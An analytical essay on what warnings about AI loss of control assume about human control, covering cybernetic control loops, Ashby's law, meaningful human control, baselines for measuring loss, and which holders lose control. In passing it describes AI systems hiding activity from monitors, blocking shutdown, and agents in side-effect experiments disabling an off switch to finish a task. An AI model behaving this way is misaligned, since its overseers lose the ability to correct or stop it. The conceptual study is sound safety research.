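# What Level of Human Control AI Loss-of-Control Warnings Assume

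## What it means to have control and to lose it

In discussions of AI, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, or can no longer steer the things that have come to depend on those systems. The worry dates from the early days of computer science, and governments and security services now share it. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, spoke of autonomous AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library quoted him in a briefing for a parliamentary debate in January 2026.

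Warnings about losing control of AI, like McCallum's, presuppose that somebody controls AI today, or controls something larger that AI might disturb, but they seldom describe that control. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, gathered more than thirty published statements of the "AI control problem" and merged them into the single question of how humanity can "remain safely in control" while still benefiting from an intelligence greater than its own. The word "remain" assumes that humanity is in control now. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes it, places runaway systems "outside of anyone's control", which also leaves open what being under control would mean. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even long works on the subject do not first establish what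 control is. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, found writers using "loss of control" for events as different as the sudden escape of a powerful system from a laboratory, a slow weakening of humanity's position, and failures of products already on sale.

One exception is the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. *The Oversight Game* (2025) quotes its definition of control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. This definition works well enough for one piece of software that a person can switch off, but it is less useful for a ministry, an economy or a food supply, which some warnings are about.

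### The control loop and the four requirements

A thermostat that keeps an office within two degrees of 20°C shows how control works. A sensor measures the air temperature, the thermostat compares the reading with the target and selects heating, cooling or nothing, and the equipment acts. The temperature changes, and the sensor measures it again. Chin and colleagues call these steps sensing, decision-making and intervention. They take the loop from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations. If any step fails, the room drifts toward the outdoor temperature.

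Somebody in the office chose the thermostat's 20°C setting, and an account of control has to include that person. Chin and colleagues therefore define control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" that would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because the result was luck. "Plausibly" and "reliably" have no fixed values and depend on circumstances. A moon landing was out of reach for nearly all of history but was a reasonable goal by the middle of the twentieth century. An engineer can specify that a machine must run 95% of the time, while an artist who wants to make good art has no such figure. So two people can agree on every fact and still disagree over whether anyone was in control, unless they settled beforehand how much reliability is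 enough.

The definition has four requirements, which can be illustrated with a delivery company. The company must be able to set goals and replace them, so that when snow closes a road, it can drop the planned route and find another. It needs a working control loop, which means knowing where its trucks are, deciding what to do and getting instructions to the drivers. It needs what cyberneticists call requisite variety, which is enough capacity to counter the things that go wrong. And because it works through other people, it needs goal alignment, meaning that what the drivers are trying to do must fit with prompt delivery. This applies only to goals that affect deliveries, so it doesn't matter whether a driver also hopes to learn the guitar at weekends.

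A holder (the person or group whose control is in question) can have control of one goal and lack it for another. A delivery company, for example, controls whether parcels arrive but leaves the driving to the driver. Chin and colleagues also deny that anyone ever has absolute control, since loops break, capacity runs out and every helper has some discretion. That is a milder claim than another writer's view, which they report, that humans never had control.

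AI can damage each requirement without being very capable. People who rely on AI advice for a long time can become worse at making decisions themselves. Air Canada's chatbot promised discounts that the airline's policy did not allow, which was a failure of alignment between the company and its tool. Fake evidence made with AI can overwhelm a court, whose capacity to check documents has not grown. As the court example shows, human control can fall without any AI system gaining control, because the environment has become harder to manage.

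Chin and colleagues arrive at these cases because they ask what people can get done, and only secondarily what people can make a machine do. For example, a farmer with a good harvest still goes hungry if he cannot cook. Safety engineers often take a different approach. Barrett and colleagues use a method called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which a controller keeps a system inside written safety constraints, and control is lost once the system operates outside them. This gives a much clearer test, which an inspector could apply. But someone has to write the constraints, and a population that could no longer change them would count as having lost no control as long as the system stayed within them. The broader notion seems better for warnings about whole societies. In that sense, control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including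 by correcting or stopping whatever gets in the way.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

One of the four requirements rests on a theorem that the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The theorem concerns a table with a row for every disturbance, a column for every response, and the resulting outcome in each cell. It assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always gives the same response gets a different outcome for each disturbance. Ashby calls the number of distinct states a thing can take its "variety". If the table has *r* rows and *c* columns, the regulator cannot reduce the variety of the outcomes below *r*/*c*.

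A dial with eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, illustrates this. A disturbance moves the pointer to any one of the eight positions, and the regulator may then turn it forward by 0, 1, 2 or 3 places, with 0 following 7. The regulator can always reach 0 from 5, 6, 7 and 0. It cannot reach 0 from 1, 2, 3 or 4, but it can always reach 4 from those positions. The regulator can therefore limit the outcomes to two, but not to one. Each response leads to a given outcome from only one position, so the four responses can bring at most four of the eight disturbances to the same outcome.

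Ashby usually counted variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

In base 2, the dial has 3 bits of variety in its disturbances and 2 bits in its responses, which leaves at least 1 bit, or two outcomes. Ashby's phrase "variety can destroy variety" means that when the disturbances are fixed, only adding responses can lower that minimum.

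The law gives only the minimum number of outcomes, and a regulator with four responses can do worse by choosing them badly. The minimum also depends on the assumption that no outcome repeats within a column. Suppose opposite pointer positions are equally acceptable, so that 0 counts the same as 4, 1 the same as 5, and so on. Each outcome now appears twice in every column, and the minimum drops to 8/(2 × 4) = 1, so four responses are enough. Ashby worked out this relaxed case himself, and *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, gives a living example: a bacterium copes with a complicated environment even though it can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements.

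The relaxed case matters for people in charge of AI systems because they will always have fewer responses than a busy system has possible actions. They do not need a separate response to each action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends bounded permissions, automated checks and separate authorisation for consequential steps, which keep a system's activity within limits that people can assess. In Ashby's terms, these measures reduce the disturbances before anyone has to respond to them.

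Ashby distinguished regulation, which holds an outcome steady against disturbance, from control, which is choosing the outcome. A controller with a perfect regulator at its command has complete control of the result. People commonly called Hitler's control over Germany total, but Ashby applied his law of requisite variety and reckoned that, as a regulator, Hitler amounted to "just 1 man-power". He meant this as an exact statement for the future to test. The obvious way past this limit is to work through deputies, but then the deputies' goals start to matter. Aligning those goals is in tension with requisite variety, because rules that keep a subordinate in line also remove responses the subordinate might have needed. Chin and colleagues give the example of knowledge workers, whose managers can lose the result they want by restricting too closely how the work is done.

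### Yampolskiy's four types of control

Deputies can also differ in how much they read into an order. Yampolskiy sorts control over AI by this measure, using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order but takes the passenger to the gym because it has judged that a workout would do them good. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) adopt this scheme in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, but rename the aligned type "intention-based" to avoid confusion with AI alignment in general.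 They count control as lost when the implicit or intention-based kind fails, so that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system.

Yampolskiy concludes that people can have control or safety, but not both. He argues that literal obedience is dangerous and in some cases impossible, since no machine can fully comply with the order "Disobey me". Each step away from literal obedience protects people from their own bad orders but also moves decisions from them to the machine. At the far end, the machine may treat people well, but they are no longer in charge.

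The trade-off is real for a single order. It is less convincing for a standing arrangement, because the four types describe how a machine interprets instructions and leave out whether anyone can overrule it. In a car of the delegated type, a passenger keeps control if the car obeys "no, take me home", much as the delivery company keeps control of its drivers, and loses it if the car ignores her. Yampolskiy's argument is stronger for the case he set out to study, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because people might not understand its plans well enough to know when to overrule them.

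### Meaningful human control

A separate line of thought began with autonomous weapons. Diplomats and campaigners wanted humans to stay involved in decisions to kill, but requiring a human "in the loop" turned out to guarantee very little. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* recounts that a person can be involved without being effective, especially with systems that work at a pace and scale far beyond human ability. This led to the demand that control be "meaningful". In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to specify what "meaningful" requires. One of their starting points is that an operator whose task is to push a button by reflex when a light comes on has hardly any control, despite being present and making a causal difference.

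They propose two necessary conditions. *Tracking* means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts in its environment. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. In one experiment they cite, an image classifier was very successful at telling wolves from huskies, but researchers then found that it was relying on the snow in the background of most wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

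*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do, including the effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that they must answer for it but overrate what it can do. The condition fails because no single person has both kinds of understanding, even though both exist within the organisation.

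Meaningful human control differs from control in the engineer's sense. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) describes the engineer's kind as a causal link from controller to machine, and meaningful control as a more abstract match between the machine's behaviour and people's reasons. A designer or legislator can therefore share in meaningful control without touching the machine. A system can also be under meaningful control and still be used wrongly. A commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon on an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions for meaningful control, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that result because satisfying them is what makes the commander culpable.

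The tracking condition's weakness is the word "relevant". The condition requires a system to respond to human reasons but doesn't specify whose, so people who agree on the theory can disagree about any given machine. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, add a difficulty about time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes proximal reasons, such as the intention to send this draft or schedule this meeting, from distal reasons, which lie further from the action. It points out that an agent can track proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track distal ones. For example, an assistant could book every meeting its user asks for and leave no time for the project the meetings were about.

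### Oversight, influence and alignment

Writers on AI often use three neighbouring words as if they meant control.

Oversight is watching and reviewing what a system does. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) describes an overseer as someone outside the main chain of decision who is prepared to monitor and able to step in, and says that merely rubber-stamping outputs is not meaningful oversight. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome. A clerk might see every refund that an AI agent grants, but only one second after the money has irretrievably left the account. The clerk can monitor the refunds but cannot control them.

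Influence is any effect on what happens. In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), one system controls another only if its influence can bring about the states the controller wants. People who rate a chatbot's answers may nudge the next version, but they cannot choose what it becomes, so they influence it without controlling it.

Alignment concerns a system's aims. A model may pursue aims its developer never intended (misalignment) and still be under control if it runs on a machine that has no network connection and that staff can switch off at any time. Uuk and colleagues accordingly hold that alignment with the developer's objectives is sufficient for control but not necessary. It is sufficient only for control by the developer. A system aligned with its developer may ignore its user, and one that pursues its own idea of people's welfare may act on its own judgment, like the car on its way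 to the gym.

### Active and passive loss

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes two broad kinds of loss of control. In *active* loss, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, such as hiding what they are doing from a monitor or blocking an attempt to shut them down. Someone may have deliberately designed the system to be hard to stop, either to do harm or to protect it from interference. The behaviour may also be unintended and come from misalignment, and researchers have paid the most attention to this unintended kind. In *passive* loss, people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. According to the House of Lords Library, passive loss can also result from automation bias, which is excessive trust in a machine's decisions, and from competition that pushes organisations to automate more than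 they can supervise.

In terms of the loop, active loss is interference with sensing or intervention. In passive loss, every sensor and switch may still work, but people have stopped using them or can no longer use them effectively. Passive loss doesn't quite fit the idea of control as an ability. If bank staff could overrule a lending model and choose not to, they have arguably lost nothing yet. But the ability fades with disuse. After some years, the staff who knew how to judge a loan have left, and those who remain can't tell which of the model's decisions look wrong, so the override button is no use to them. It would be hard to say exactly when control was lost. The two kinds of loss can also occur together, as when a system deceives a monitor whose reports people had already stopped reading.

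### The four parts of a loss claim

A complete claim about loss of control has four parts: a holder, an object, a baseline and a threshold. The holder is whoever loses control. The object is what they controlled, which may be a model, a deployed product, an institution or the course of society. The baseline is the level of control used for comparison, and the threshold is how far control must fall from that level to count as lost. McCallum's sentence includes an object, autonomous AI systems, and a very broad holder, humans, but no baseline or threshold.

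A flight crew might be said to lose control over its aircraft's path, relative to how the aircraft responds in ordinary flight, when the crew cannot return it to a chosen height and heading within thirty seconds. Thirty seconds is only an illustration, but the definition needs some time limit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe collision-avoidance systems that automatically swerve an aircraft out of danger. Pilots let these systems act by default but can override them. The crew is not steering during the swerve, but by this definition it still has control as long as the override works. If the override jams and the crew cannot return the aircraft to the chosen height and heading within thirty seconds, it has lost control.

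Suppose a software company gives an AI agent access to its code to fix bugs, and on the first day its engineers can cut off that access within a minute. The company loses control relative to that first day when the agent goes beyond its authorised scope (the actions the company has permitted) and the engineers need more than an hour to stop it. If they stop it in forty seconds, the agent has misbehaved but the company has kept control. The answer can differ for another holder of control, such as the company's customers. They could never stop the agent, so they have lost nothing since the first day, but they may have lost a good deal since the year before, when they could telephone someone who would correct a mistake.

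## Compared with what: the possible baselines

Two people can agree on how much control humans have today and still disagree about how much humans have lost, because they compare today with different baselines. There are at least six possible baselines, and the example of an invented city shows how much they can differ.

Each year the city settles 100 important matters, such as its budget, the number of hospital beds and the rules for social housing. Ten years ago humans decided 80 of them, and fixed rules and old software settled the other 20. Today humans decide 60 and AI agents decide 40. Researchers at the local university estimate that humans would now decide 70 if the city had never adopted AI agents, because ordinary software would have taken over another ten. They also estimate that humans would decide 61 if one developer, Alder, had not sold agents but its rivals had. A citizens'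 assembly has concluded that humans ought to decide 90. The council authorised the agents to decide 35.

| Baseline | Matters humans decide at the baseline | Compared with today's 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Control held earlier | 80 | 20 fewer |
| Authorised scope | 65, leaving 35 to the agents | breach of 5 |
| Control without the AI | 70 | 10 fewer |
| Control if only Alder had abstained | 61 | 1 fewer |
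| Control people ought to have | 90 | 30 fewer |
| Full collective command | no figure | no figure |

Control held earlier is the easiest baseline to check, because the city can look it up in old minutes. But the 20-point fall from that level includes the effects of every cause, including ordinary software that would have arrived anyway. Measured against the counterfactual baseline, control without the AI, the loss is 10 points, because this comparison excludes the effect of that software. If the counterfactual removes only Alder, the loss is 1 point.

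The 5-point breach measures how far the agents have exceeded their permissions. The council could reduce it to zero by authorising 40 decisions instead of 35, but humans would still decide only 60. The 30-point gap is a shortfall from a standard, not strictly a loss, because humans in this city never decided 90 matters. Anyone who cites the gap therefore has to defend the standard.

Full collective command would mean that humanity as a whole chooses its future and reliably brings it about. Chin and colleagues describe a similar account by Bales, in which people suffer "disenfranchisement" when AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. Setting this baseline at 100 and reporting a loss of 40 would be a mistake, because the list counts decisions that people make separately, and separate decisions don't add up to joint command. Every government could set its own country's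 carbon emissions, with no machine involved, and together they could still produce a climate that none of them chose. So humans might decide all 100 matters and still have very little collective command. History can't supply a figure either, because there is no earlier period in which humanity clearly had such command.

### Worse than before, or worse than otherwise

Philosophers face the same choice when they define harm. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends a version of the counterfactual account, under which an event harms someone overall if they would have been better off without it. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a historical baseline, under which an event harms someone if it causes them to be worse off than they were before. So even on Zhou's view, the city's fall from 80 to 60 doesn't count against AI until someone shows that AI caused it.

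The counterfactual baseline seems fairer to the technology, but nobody can observe it. Adam Wingårdh argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that this is more than a practical difficulty, because in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the event nor true that they would not. The city's figure of 70 is open to the same doubt. Without AI agents, the city might have hired more clerks, bought more ordinary software or merged with its neighbour, and there may be no fact about which it would have done. The figure's reliability would then depend on the alternative the researchers assumed, so they should say what it was.

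The choice of alternative can reverse a verdict about harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, gives the example of an autonomous car that finds a stationary car ahead on a highway. The autonomous car is designed to give its driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over after an alert, but it will crash in eight. It steers into the safety fence, injuring him. If the only alternative was to hit the stationary car, steering into the fence spared Bob a much worse injury. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. If that alternative is included, the car's choice left him worse off than he could have been.

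Beckers and colleagues' formal model treats the dispute as a disagreement about which alternatives to list, though they don't try to settle it. The same disagreement can arise over control. "Without the AI" may mean a city with no agents or one whose agents draft each decision for a person to make. If humans would decide 85 matters under the second arrangement, the loss rises from 10 to 25.

### Nozick's expected and moral baselines

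In "Coercion" (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick faced a similar problem in distinguishing threats from offers. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they comply, so telling them apart requires a baseline. According to Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Nozick distinguished an expected baseline, the normal course of events, from a moral baseline, the course that morality requires.

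The normal and moral baselines usually give the same result. A robber who demands money at gunpoint proposes something worse than both what normally happens and what ought to happen. The baselines give different results in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave does. The owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery.

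The owner's cruelty set the expected baseline, and a supplier of AI agents could similarly benefit from its own past conduct. Humans in the invented city have been losing two decisions a year, so everyone expects them to make 58 next year. Suppose the supplier behind this trend promises to hold the number at 60 if the city signs a longer contract. The city gains two decisions relative to the expected baseline but remains 30 short of the citizens' assembly's standard.

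Nozick's rule was to use whichever course of events the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave prefers the moral baseline, so he has received a threat. Kiener reports that Daniel Lyons criticised the rule for resting on the recipient's subjective preference, and this seems a serious problem when applying the rule to AI. Residents who like the convenience of the agents may prefer 58 to 90, and that preference may come from years of living with them.

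Harry Frankfurt objected that the expected baseline is unstable. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) gives his example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a worse offer. Kiener explains that David Zimmerman kept a morally neutral baseline and added a different test, under which an offer can coerce if the person making it also keeps the recipient from something better. For example, an employer might offer a badly paid job while blocking the worker's search for another. By this test, the supplier's contract looks worse if the supplier has already bought and closed the firms that would have helped the city keep humans in charge of decisions.

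A moral baseline also needs a way to distinguish a loss from a benefit that never came. Beckers and colleagues use a "default utility", a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, but he had no claim to them. If Batman is a professional golfer and Robin is his caddy, who has received new clubs every season, it becomes reasonable to set the default at receiving them. Keeping the clubs can then count as harm, even though Batman does the same thing in both cases. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default and accept that reasonable people will disagree about it.

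They do object to one alternative baseline, a default *action* such as following clinical guidelines. Suppose a doctor prescribes the recommended drug and the patient has a rare reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor took the default action, so by that baseline there was no harm. Using authorised scope as the baseline has the same problem, because an agent that never exceeds its permissions can never count as causing a loss of control, even if those permissions leave almost nothing for humans to decide.

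### When another developer would have done the same

Alder's agents make 12 of the city's decisions. If Alder had stayed out of the market, the city would have bought agents from Alder's rivals for 11 of them, and only one would have been left to a human. Philosophers call this preemption, in which one event produces a result that another would otherwise have produced.

In a standard example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died either way, so under the counterfactual account the heart attack did him no overall harm. Several philosophers think this result refutes the account. Hanna accepts the result, with a qualification about how painful each death would be, but says the heart attack was still harmful in one respect. In a version by Beckers and colleagues, an autonomous military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were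 about to attack. The refugees would have died anyway, yet it seems plain that the drone harmed them.

They separate causing a result from making a difference to it. To test whether the heart attack caused Batman's death, they hold fixed the actual fact that the cannonball did not kill him, then remove the heart attack. Batman lives, so the heart attack was a cause. Similarly, if we hold fixed that the rivals' agents did not take over those 12 matters and remove Alder's agents, the matters go back to whoever or whatever handled them before. Alder's agents therefore caused the transfer of all 12, although Alder's withdrawal would have returned only one to a human.

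The problem gets worse when several developers are in this position. Suppose Alder and two rivals supply all the city's agents. If any one of them were absent, humans would regain one decision, so each can truthfully report an effect of 1 point, for a total of 3. If all three were absent, humans would regain ten decisions, so 7 points of the loss appear in no developer's account.

A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes a related mistake, reasoning that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. That would hold if the risks added up. But if three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing the same catastrophe, the total risk is 99.2%. If one of them leaves, it falls to 96%, a drop of 3.2 percentage points, or about a thirty-first of the total.

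Derek Parfit suggested that events can harm someone together even when neither does so alone. If two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, only the two shots together made a difference. *Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) examines several attempts to define this idea precisely. In the simplest, a group of events harms someone if they would have been better off had none of the events happened, and if no smaller part of the group passes the same test. The second condition excludes irrelevant events, such as a blackbird singing nearby. In the city example, however, it oddly excludes the ten-point loss too. Alder passes the test by itself, with its 1 point, so the three developers fail it as a group.

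Neil Feit's version fixes this by measuring harm in degrees. The three developers jointly cause a ten-point loss because no smaller group accounts for all ten points. Carlson and colleagues reject Feit's version for another reason. A man with a terrible headache takes two painkillers, when one would have cured it and the second adds only heartburn. Given that he took the other, each pill made him worse off, so under Feit's account the pair harmed him. But he is better off than if he had taken neither, so the pair also benefited him, and it can't have done both overall. Similarly, two AI monitors might each give a power plant's operators a clear picture but together overwhelm them with duplicate alarms, while still leaving them better informed than they would be with no monitor. It seems safer to report the plain comparison, 70 decisions without the developers and 60 with them, than to derive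 a verdict from their separate effects.

Another test, which Hanna attributes to Matthew Hanser, removes the event and every relevantly similar event. For the city, this is the baseline without any AI agents. Hanser doubted that anyone could say which events are similar without already having a theory of harm. This is less of a problem here because "agents sold to the city" is a clear enough class, but it would be harder to say what counts as similar if someone asked whether the class also includes ordinary automation.

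Even the baseline for a single developer must be chosen carefully. Hanna discusses an enraged man who chokes a philosopher but would otherwise have dismembered him. Under a simple counterfactual test, the choking benefits the philosopher. For people who act freely, Hanna instead compares the act with a world in which they do nothing of that type. In this case, that is a world in which the man doesn't try to hurt the philosopher at all. By the same reasoning, "had Alder abstained" should mean that Alder sold no agents. Otherwise, Alder could improve its record by keeping a more reckless product in reserve and pointing out that it sold the milder one.

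Alder's 1 point is still useful because it measures what the company's withdrawal would achieve if nobody followed, which its directors need to know when deciding whether to withdraw alone. It is a poor answer for residents who ask how much control they have lost to AI.

### Baselines in research on AI side effects

Computer scientists needed baselines when they tried to build agents that do a job without wrecking things around them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three, using simple programs that learned from rewards in small grid worlds. At each step the program received

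reward − *β* × *d*(current state; baseline state)

Here *d* measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, a program will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward is large, but will avoid breaking a vase needlessly.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the program began. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is an irreversible departure from the starting state, so under some versions of the penalty the program took the dish off the belt, although nobody had asked it to. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Using an earlier level of human control as a target has the same fault. A rule that held the city to its original 80 decisions would count the voters' choice to automate parking permits as damage.

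The inaction baseline compares the actual world with the world as it would be if the program had done nothing from the beginning. The person would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the program leaves it alone. In another test, the program earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it to where it would break. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the program collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The counterfactual baseline could misfire in the same way. Suppose an AI system had given residents a new say over their flood defences. If its penalty covered every departure from the world without the system, it would have a reason to take that say away.

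Penalising only reductions can avoid this, but in a test with an off switch, it led programs using the inaction baseline to disable the switch so that they could finish their task, presumably because staying on added to their options. Programs penalised for changes in either direction left the switch alone. Both penalties were based on what the program itself could still reach or achieve, which is not the same as people's control over it.

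At each step, the stepwise-inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the program had done nothing in place of its *last* action. Each action is then penalized only once, which removes the reason to undo a rescue. But comparing only the current states misses delayed effects. If the program puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both worlds forward, with the program inactive in each, and compare what follows. This still leaves a problem, which they illustrate with a car on a winding road. If the program is driving, doing nothing always leads to a crash, so both projections end in one and the program receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

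The city example resembles the winding road. If the council switched off every agent tonight, humans might manage only 50 decisions, because experienced clerks have left and the remaining officials depend on the agents' reports. Compared with that, the agents appear to add ten human decisions. The more a city depends on its AI, the better the AI looks by this baseline. A "without the AI" baseline therefore needs to specify when the AI's absence begins. The estimate is 70 decisions if the city never adopted agents and 50 if it drops them overnight.

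Krakovna and colleagues also showed that a good baseline can fail if the measure of deviation is poor. A measure that only asks whether the program can return to the baseline gives the maximum penalty after any irreversible act, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, takes an average over all possible states *s*:

*d* = average over *s* of max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*), 0)

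*R* ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the program can reach *s* from a given state. The formula counts each reduction separately, so a new option can't cancel out a lost one. But with a plain tally, humans in the city could lose control of the budget, gain control of the colour of the park benches, and still decide 60 matters, so the table of baselines would not change.

### A system that nobody ever controlled

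Suppose a trading agent has run from the start on machines that nobody can reach and has never obeyed an instruction. Its makers have never had control over it, so they have lost none if the baseline is the control they held earlier.

That answer depends on what was being controlled. The day before the agent arrived, the supervisors of the stock exchange could halt trading within a minute, and now they can't. They have lost control of the market compared both with that day and with a world without the agent. So a system can cause people to lose control of something else even if they never controlled the system itself.

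The makers' relation to the agent itself is still a problem on two baselines, what they authorised and what control they ought to have had. If they authorised the agent to trade only in certain shares, it breaches that limit whenever it trades in others. If they ought to have been able to stop it, they fall short of that standard, though "never gained control" describes their position better than "lost control". Whether lacking control they never had counts as a deprivation depends on what they, or the public, were entitled to expect.

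For open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, whether control has been lost depends on whose control is being considered. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a provider can quickly withdraw a closed model but can't effectively recall an open one. The developer of an open model therefore gives up the power to withdraw it on the day of release, but members of the public never had that power.

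Warnings about superintelligence often concern a system that doesn't exist yet, so "humanity will lose control of superintelligence" makes literal sense only if people control it for a while first. If it would be uncontrollable from the start, people must lose something they already have, such as their say over governments, armies or food supplies.

### A norm that slips each year

The city went from 80 human decisions to 60 over ten years, losing two a year. If the council had a rule against losing more than three in any year, the city would have passed the check every time and still lost a quarter of its human decisions. If the same limit had applied to the total loss from the original 80, the city would have exceeded it in the second year, when the total reached four.

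Ecologists call a gradual change in what people accept as normal "shifting baseline syndrome". *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages judge the state of nature. In 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction (86%), older people had the higher baseline, meaning they remembered or expected a healthier environment. Among Italian fishers, the youngest generation named over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did.

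The 86% figure makes the evidence look more consistent than it is. Thirteen further measures were unclear or conflicting, and the count doesn't account for effect size or statistical significance. About four-fifths of the measures came from people such as fishers and farmers, and the studies averaged only 2 out of 5 for quality. None of the studies concerned control over machines. Still, the mechanism should carry over fairly easily, since a clerk who starts working for the city after the agents arrive has no memory of making the decisions the agents now make. There may also be fewer records the clerk could learn this from, because offices seldom write down which decisions a person could once have overruled.

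AI developers face a version of this problem when they assess marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to a baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model and a competitor's model as possible baselines. Several companies' safety policies include the last one. Williams and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases in risk go unnoticed and accumulate. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. Under the second baseline, every model can look safe enough while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*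 warns that risk could grow exponentially. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original.

A baseline can move without getting lower. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The baseline changes with each new system, but no change may reduce safety. The damage in the city came from combining a moving baseline with an allowance of three decisions a year.

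Other baselines can also become less reliable. The authorised scope widens if the council approves each breach afterwards. The standard for how much control people ought to have drops if each generation bases its idea of a reasonable share on the share it grew up with. The baseline without AI doesn't depend on anyone's expectations, but it gets harder to estimate each year, as fewer people remember how the city worked before the agents and fewer places remain that never adopted them. A dated record of who could make or overrule which decisions would help with all three, if someone makes it before human control starts to decline.

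## Whose control: users, developers, states or humanity

A record of who could overrule which decisions would often show control passing from one holder to another. Suppose a developer changes its model overnight so that it stops answering questions about drug doses. A nurse who used the model to check prescriptions can no longer do so, and her hospital has to find another way to catch mistakes. The nurse and the hospital have lost control, while the developer has kept it because the change worked as intended. The health ministry, which had demanded the change for months, has gained control. Anyone who says "we are losing control" therefore has to answer the computer scientist Edward Lee's question of who "we" are.

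### What each holder can decide and do

Chin and colleagues sort holders of control into three scales: individuals, coordinated groups and humanity. The middle scale ranges from a small firm to a nation state and even the international system, so it includes holders with very different powers.

| Holder | Goals it can set | Means of acting |
|---|---|---|
| User | What to ask for, and whether to act on the answer | Instructions, the product's settings, switching to another product |
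| Deploying organisation | Which tasks the system does, and with what permissions | Access rights, staff who check the work, ending the contract |
| Developer | How the model behaves for everybody who uses it | Training, updates, monitoring, withdrawing a closed model |
| State | What companies and citizens may do with AI | Law, purchasing, inspection, force |
| "Anyone" | None of its own | Whatever means any holder has |
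| Humanity | Shared targets, where governments agree on them | Treaties, carried out by national governments |

A user's control can depend heavily on the developer's decisions. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the experimenters then removed without warning. After losing it, these people solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had it. An assistant may let a user do more, but if she also becomes worse at working alone, whoever can withdraw the assistant has more power over her.

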